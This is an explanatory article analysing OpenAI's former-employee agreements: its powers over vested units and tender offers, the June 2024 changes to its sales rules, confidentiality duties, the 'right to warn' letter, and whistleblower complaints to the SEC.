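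The Board may overturn *McLaren Macomb*. In February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew a memo calling for the ruling to be applied to agreements people had already signed (Perkins Coie, 2026). The Board applied the ruling again in April 2026, but Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) attributes this to the Board lacking the three-member majority it usually needs to overturn a precedent. The current general counsel wants to challenge the ruling, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. By September 2026 the Board had a larger Republican majority, which overturned a different precedent first.

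OpenAI's agreement might have failed even under the earlier, more lenient standard, because OpenAI had threatened benefits that employees had already accrued. The Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* recounts that a judge at the Board, applying that standard, had found the hospital's agreements lawful partly because they "did not impact their previously accrued benefits".

These defences are weakest for the people OpenAI declined to release. A mutual clause largely solves the problem of consideration, because the former employee receives the company's promise not to disparage them in return. Senior managers cannot rely on *McLaren Macomb*. The founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI by 2021, before California extended its law to separation agreements.

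## What the letters left out: share sales and confidentiality

A former employee with a valid release from the non-disparagement clause could still depend on OpenAI for most of their savings. In the release letters, the company promised not to cancel vested units, but it did not promise that people could sell them. The letters also left in place former employees' duty to keep the company's information secret.

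### OpenAI's powers over vested units

Under the holding-company documents, which Altman had signed, the only practical way for people to sell vested units was through a tender offer. OpenAI's 2023 agreement barred anyone from transferring their interest without the company's consent, so a former employee could not just find a private buyer. The holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI company, decided when to hold a tender offer, how many units people could sell and at what price. It also chose "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate". OpenAI could therefore keep its promise not to cancel anyone's vested units and still prevent a critic from selling units worth millions of dollars on paper.

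OpenAI could also reduce a holding to zero. Apart from the rule about signing a release, it could cancel someone's vested units only if it had removed them as a member on certain grounds, mainly "Cause" or a good-faith finding that their continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company". This is narrower than the power Vox described, which covered any employee whom the company dismissed. A layoff would not obviously qualify, but a well-informed public critic might be removed on the second ground, and OpenAI would then have "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to cancel their units. The promise in the letters covers this power, since OpenAI wrote that it would not cancel "any" vested units.

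That promise did not clearly cover forced sales. OpenAI declared each departing employee a "Withdrawn Member" in its standard resignation letter. Under the 2023 agreement, withdrawn members kept a right to payouts but lost any say in the company, and OpenAI could buy them out at any time for the "Fair Market Value" of their interest.

Some former employees feared that this value might be zero. CNBC reported on June 11, 2024, that, by their account, they had to send the US tax authority a document giving the grant's fair market value as $0 whenever they received units. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. The fear was probably exaggerated, because the document gave the value on the day of the grant, when a claim on future profits can count as worthless for tax purposes. OpenAI would also have struggled to defend a price of zero for units that investors were buying.

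A forced sale at a fair price could also hurt the seller, who would miss any later growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from a little over $80 billion in mid-2024 to $852 billion in 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Each unit would have grown less than the valuation because the company issued new equity in between, but someone bought out in 2024 would still have missed a large gain.

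### The threat to block sales

OpenAI had already used its control over share sales to pressure the leaver who had hired a lawyer. It warned him in the papers it sent that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Signing did not end that control. According to CNBC, the exit papers also required anyone who wanted to sell to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

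Vox asked whether OpenAI had excluded people in this way or planned to. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This assurance covered the price but did not guarantee that a critic could sell at all. OpenAI later told CNBC that it had offered sales to all "eligible" current and former employees, regardless of what they had signed when they left. This was a broader assurance, although OpenAI decided who was eligible.

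Jacob Hilton raised the problem in a thread on X on May 24, 2024, the day after OpenAI released him. In the opening post, he wrote that he had signed his agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). He had left on good terms and had not planned to criticise the company, but the contract disappointed him. He argued that the major AI labs must protect people "who wish to speak out in the public interest", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*.

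Hilton wanted a binding promise not to retaliate. He pointed out that OpenAI could still stop people from selling their equity, which would make it effectively worthless for an unknown length of time. He believed the company was sincere about equal prices, but it had used access to sales to intimidate people before, so he expected many former employees to stay afraid. He asked OpenAI to give them a legally enforceable guarantee of equal access to sales, and said the public should not expect candour from them until it did.

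In late May, according to CNBC, another former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances" and whether it would ever force people to sell. He had not received an answer when CNBC published its report. OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

### The change of June 2024

OpenAI had held three tender rounds by then: in mid-2021, from April to June 2023, and from November 2023 to March 2024. Former employees usually sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. People who had left for a competitor could not join the official offer and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it approved.

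OpenAI gave CNBC's sources some reasons for this in an internal document. It said it wanted to avoid delaying sales by current staff and had to share certain information with everyone in the same offer. In the past, that information had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. Having to share such information is a fair reason to keep a competitor's employees out of the offer, but it does not explain why a retired researcher could sell only a fifth as much as a former colleague.

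Lawyers disagreed about how bad the arrangement was. Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was being aggressive but was "far from the only company" to do so, since private companies usually keep wide discretion over sales of their equity. Another lawyer, who spoke to CNBC anonymously, saw a plausible case that penalising people who joined competitors was a disguised non-compete agreement, which California law generally disfavours.

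OpenAI changed the rules within two weeks. In a document that CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* described on June 24, the company gave current and former staff the same sales limit and let people who worked for competitors take part in the official offers. It also said that it "will not enforce" any provision forcing people to sell at fair market value, and that it would revise its documents to match.

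Suppose a former employee had $8 million of vested units and their price did not change. Under the old $2 million limit, she would have needed four rounds to sell them all. OpenAI aimed for about one round a year, so her first and last sales would have been roughly three years apart, and until the last one she would have had a reason not to annoy the company. With the same $10 million limit that current staff already had, she could sell everything in one round.

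However, OpenAI would still put current staff first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. If investors wanted $1 billion of units, and current staff offered $900 million and former staff $400 million, former staff could sell only the remaining $100 million, a quarter of what they had offered. The woman with $8 million could then sell $2 million, the same as under the old limit.

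The new rules met most of Hilton's request but were not the enforceable guarantee he had asked for. OpenAI had announced a policy, but the 2023 agreement still let it choose who took part in each tender offer. In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other provisions it could use to penalise employees for speaking publicly, citing the power to block sales in tender offers as an example. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, would not do so, and had "updated our relevant documents accordingly". The reply did not answer the senators' question, which was odd because OpenAI had adopted equal sales limits the month before and could have told them so.

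OpenAI had little to gain from excluding a critic from a share sale, which would have caused another scandal after Altman's "full stop" assurance. But as long as former employees were unsure whether it would exclude them, those with the most equity had reason to keep quiet, even if it never excluded anyone.

### Later sales, donations and the restructuring

Former employees took part in later share sales. In December 2024 SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, offered $210 a share, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened its rules after the criticism. In August 2025, current and former staff planned to sell about $6 billion in shares, according to Clark's (2025) *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. By the October 2025 sale, each person could sell up to $30 million, and roughly 75 people sold that much, according to MIT Sloan Management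 Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. In 2026, current and former staff sold about $7 billion more in shares, to OpenAI itself.

These sales are good evidence that OpenAI did not exclude former employees as a group, but weaker evidence about how it treated individual critics, because an offer open to hundreds of former staff could still leave out one or two. Some people with a lot to lose did criticise the company, including Todor Markov, who still held OpenAI equity when he accused Altman of lying.

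The company took longer to change its rules on donations. It had sometimes let current employees give vested equity to charity, which brought tax benefits, but it did not guarantee donation rounds and expected to limit them to active staff. The June 2024 document left unclear whether former staff could take part. In comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes wrote that OpenAI had not let her donate her equity, put it in a donor-advised fund (an account for later charitable gifts) or give it to another employee. Instead, she made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80 percent of it, and she had to wait until 2023 to sell. OpenAI later opened donations to current and former employees with eligible shares, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

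In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI allocated about 26 percent of the new company's equity to current and former employees, according to the National Law Review. It also removed the profit cap on units. Former staff therefore kept their stake and could gain more from it.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI can still reduce a holding to zero. OpenAI told the senators in 2024 that it had updated its documents, but did not say which clauses it had removed, and the new equity may come with new terms. The release letters promised not to cancel "units", a form of equity that the restructuring replaced. An arbitrator would probably apply the promise to whatever people received in exchange, but former employees would be safer if it mentioned their new shares.

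### The duty of confidentiality

Former employees who sold all their equity would be free from OpenAI's control over sales, but would still have a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement covered "proprietary information", which included trade secrets and computer programs but also "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". A former employee needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of it. Even if OpenAI released former employees from the whole exit agreement, the separate confidentiality agreement they had signed on joining would still bind them.

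After the release letters, a former safety researcher could call OpenAI careless and cite its published papers as evidence. But if they had seen the company skip a particular test before launching a model, revealing it would risk a claim for breach of confidence. That information would be much more useful to the public, because outsiders can already read the papers.

Barnes listed confidentiality agreements first among the biggest forces that discourage criticism of AI labs. In her view, the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information, since confidentiality already ruled out the rest. She listed the labs' informal powers second. A lab might become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or it might enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, make life harder for their friends inside the company, or lie to other employees about the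 critic's conduct. The third force was that many researchers want to be neutral experts instead of campaigners.

This list does not include equity, but Barnes had sold all of hers before the scandal. Hilton was thinking of people who still held equity. Each may be right about different people, and someone with $8 million in units had reason to worry about both confidentiality and sales.

### The right to warn

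On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for what became known as a "right to warn". Eleven were from OpenAI. The four who still worked there and two who had left signed anonymously. Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo gave their names. Mowshowitz reproduced the letter in *OpenAI #8* (2024).

They asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it "by hindering any vested economic benefit", which would cover blocking a sale as well as cancelling units. Companies would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism, as long as people protected trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against someone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

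Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected strongly to the fourth principle. He thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, which could be dangerous and might also damage the trust that had let employees talk openly about AI risk as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He would have preferred a narrower request for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but admitted that the fourth was "asking a lot".

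Achiam had a point about the wording. The signatories agreed that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, and wanted them to remain free to go public until one existed, but did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate. His narrower version still would not have helped with the problem Barnes put first, because the only evidence of danger an employee has is often confidential. The signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies.

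The line between criticism and disclosure can also be hard to draw. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028, which he said was already public. He also said the company told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his firing.

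Aschenbrenner was about to reach his first vesting date, with equity worth close to $1 million. He said OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. Unlike in most of the other cases, OpenAI was offering him equity he did not already own, so a promise about vested equity would not have helped him.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers over alleged mishandling of information. They were current employees and the allegations concerned disclosure, so the dismissals did not in themselves break the promises OpenAI had made to former staff in 2024.

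### Reporting to the government

US law protects disclosures to a regulator more strongly than disclosures to the public. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that employees had needed the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and had been required to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips.

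The 2024 exit agreement supports the second allegation better than the first, since it let people inform government agencies but made them waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. The whistleblowers may have had other OpenAI agreements in mind. OpenAI could argue that the waiver did not cover an SEC reward, which pays for information rather than compensating anyone for a claim. An employee without a lawyer might easily have thought it did, and the SEC has penalised other companies for making staff give up such rewards. The SEC generally keeps investigations confidential unless it brings a case, and what it did with this complaint is not publicly known.

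OpenAI had an anonymous hotline for concerns by June 2024 and later published its policy on raising them. Under that policy, employees can report problems inside the company or to government agencies, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against them for it. This meets part of what the signatories of the June letter asked for, but it does not let a former employee publish confidential evidence if the company and regulators do nothing.
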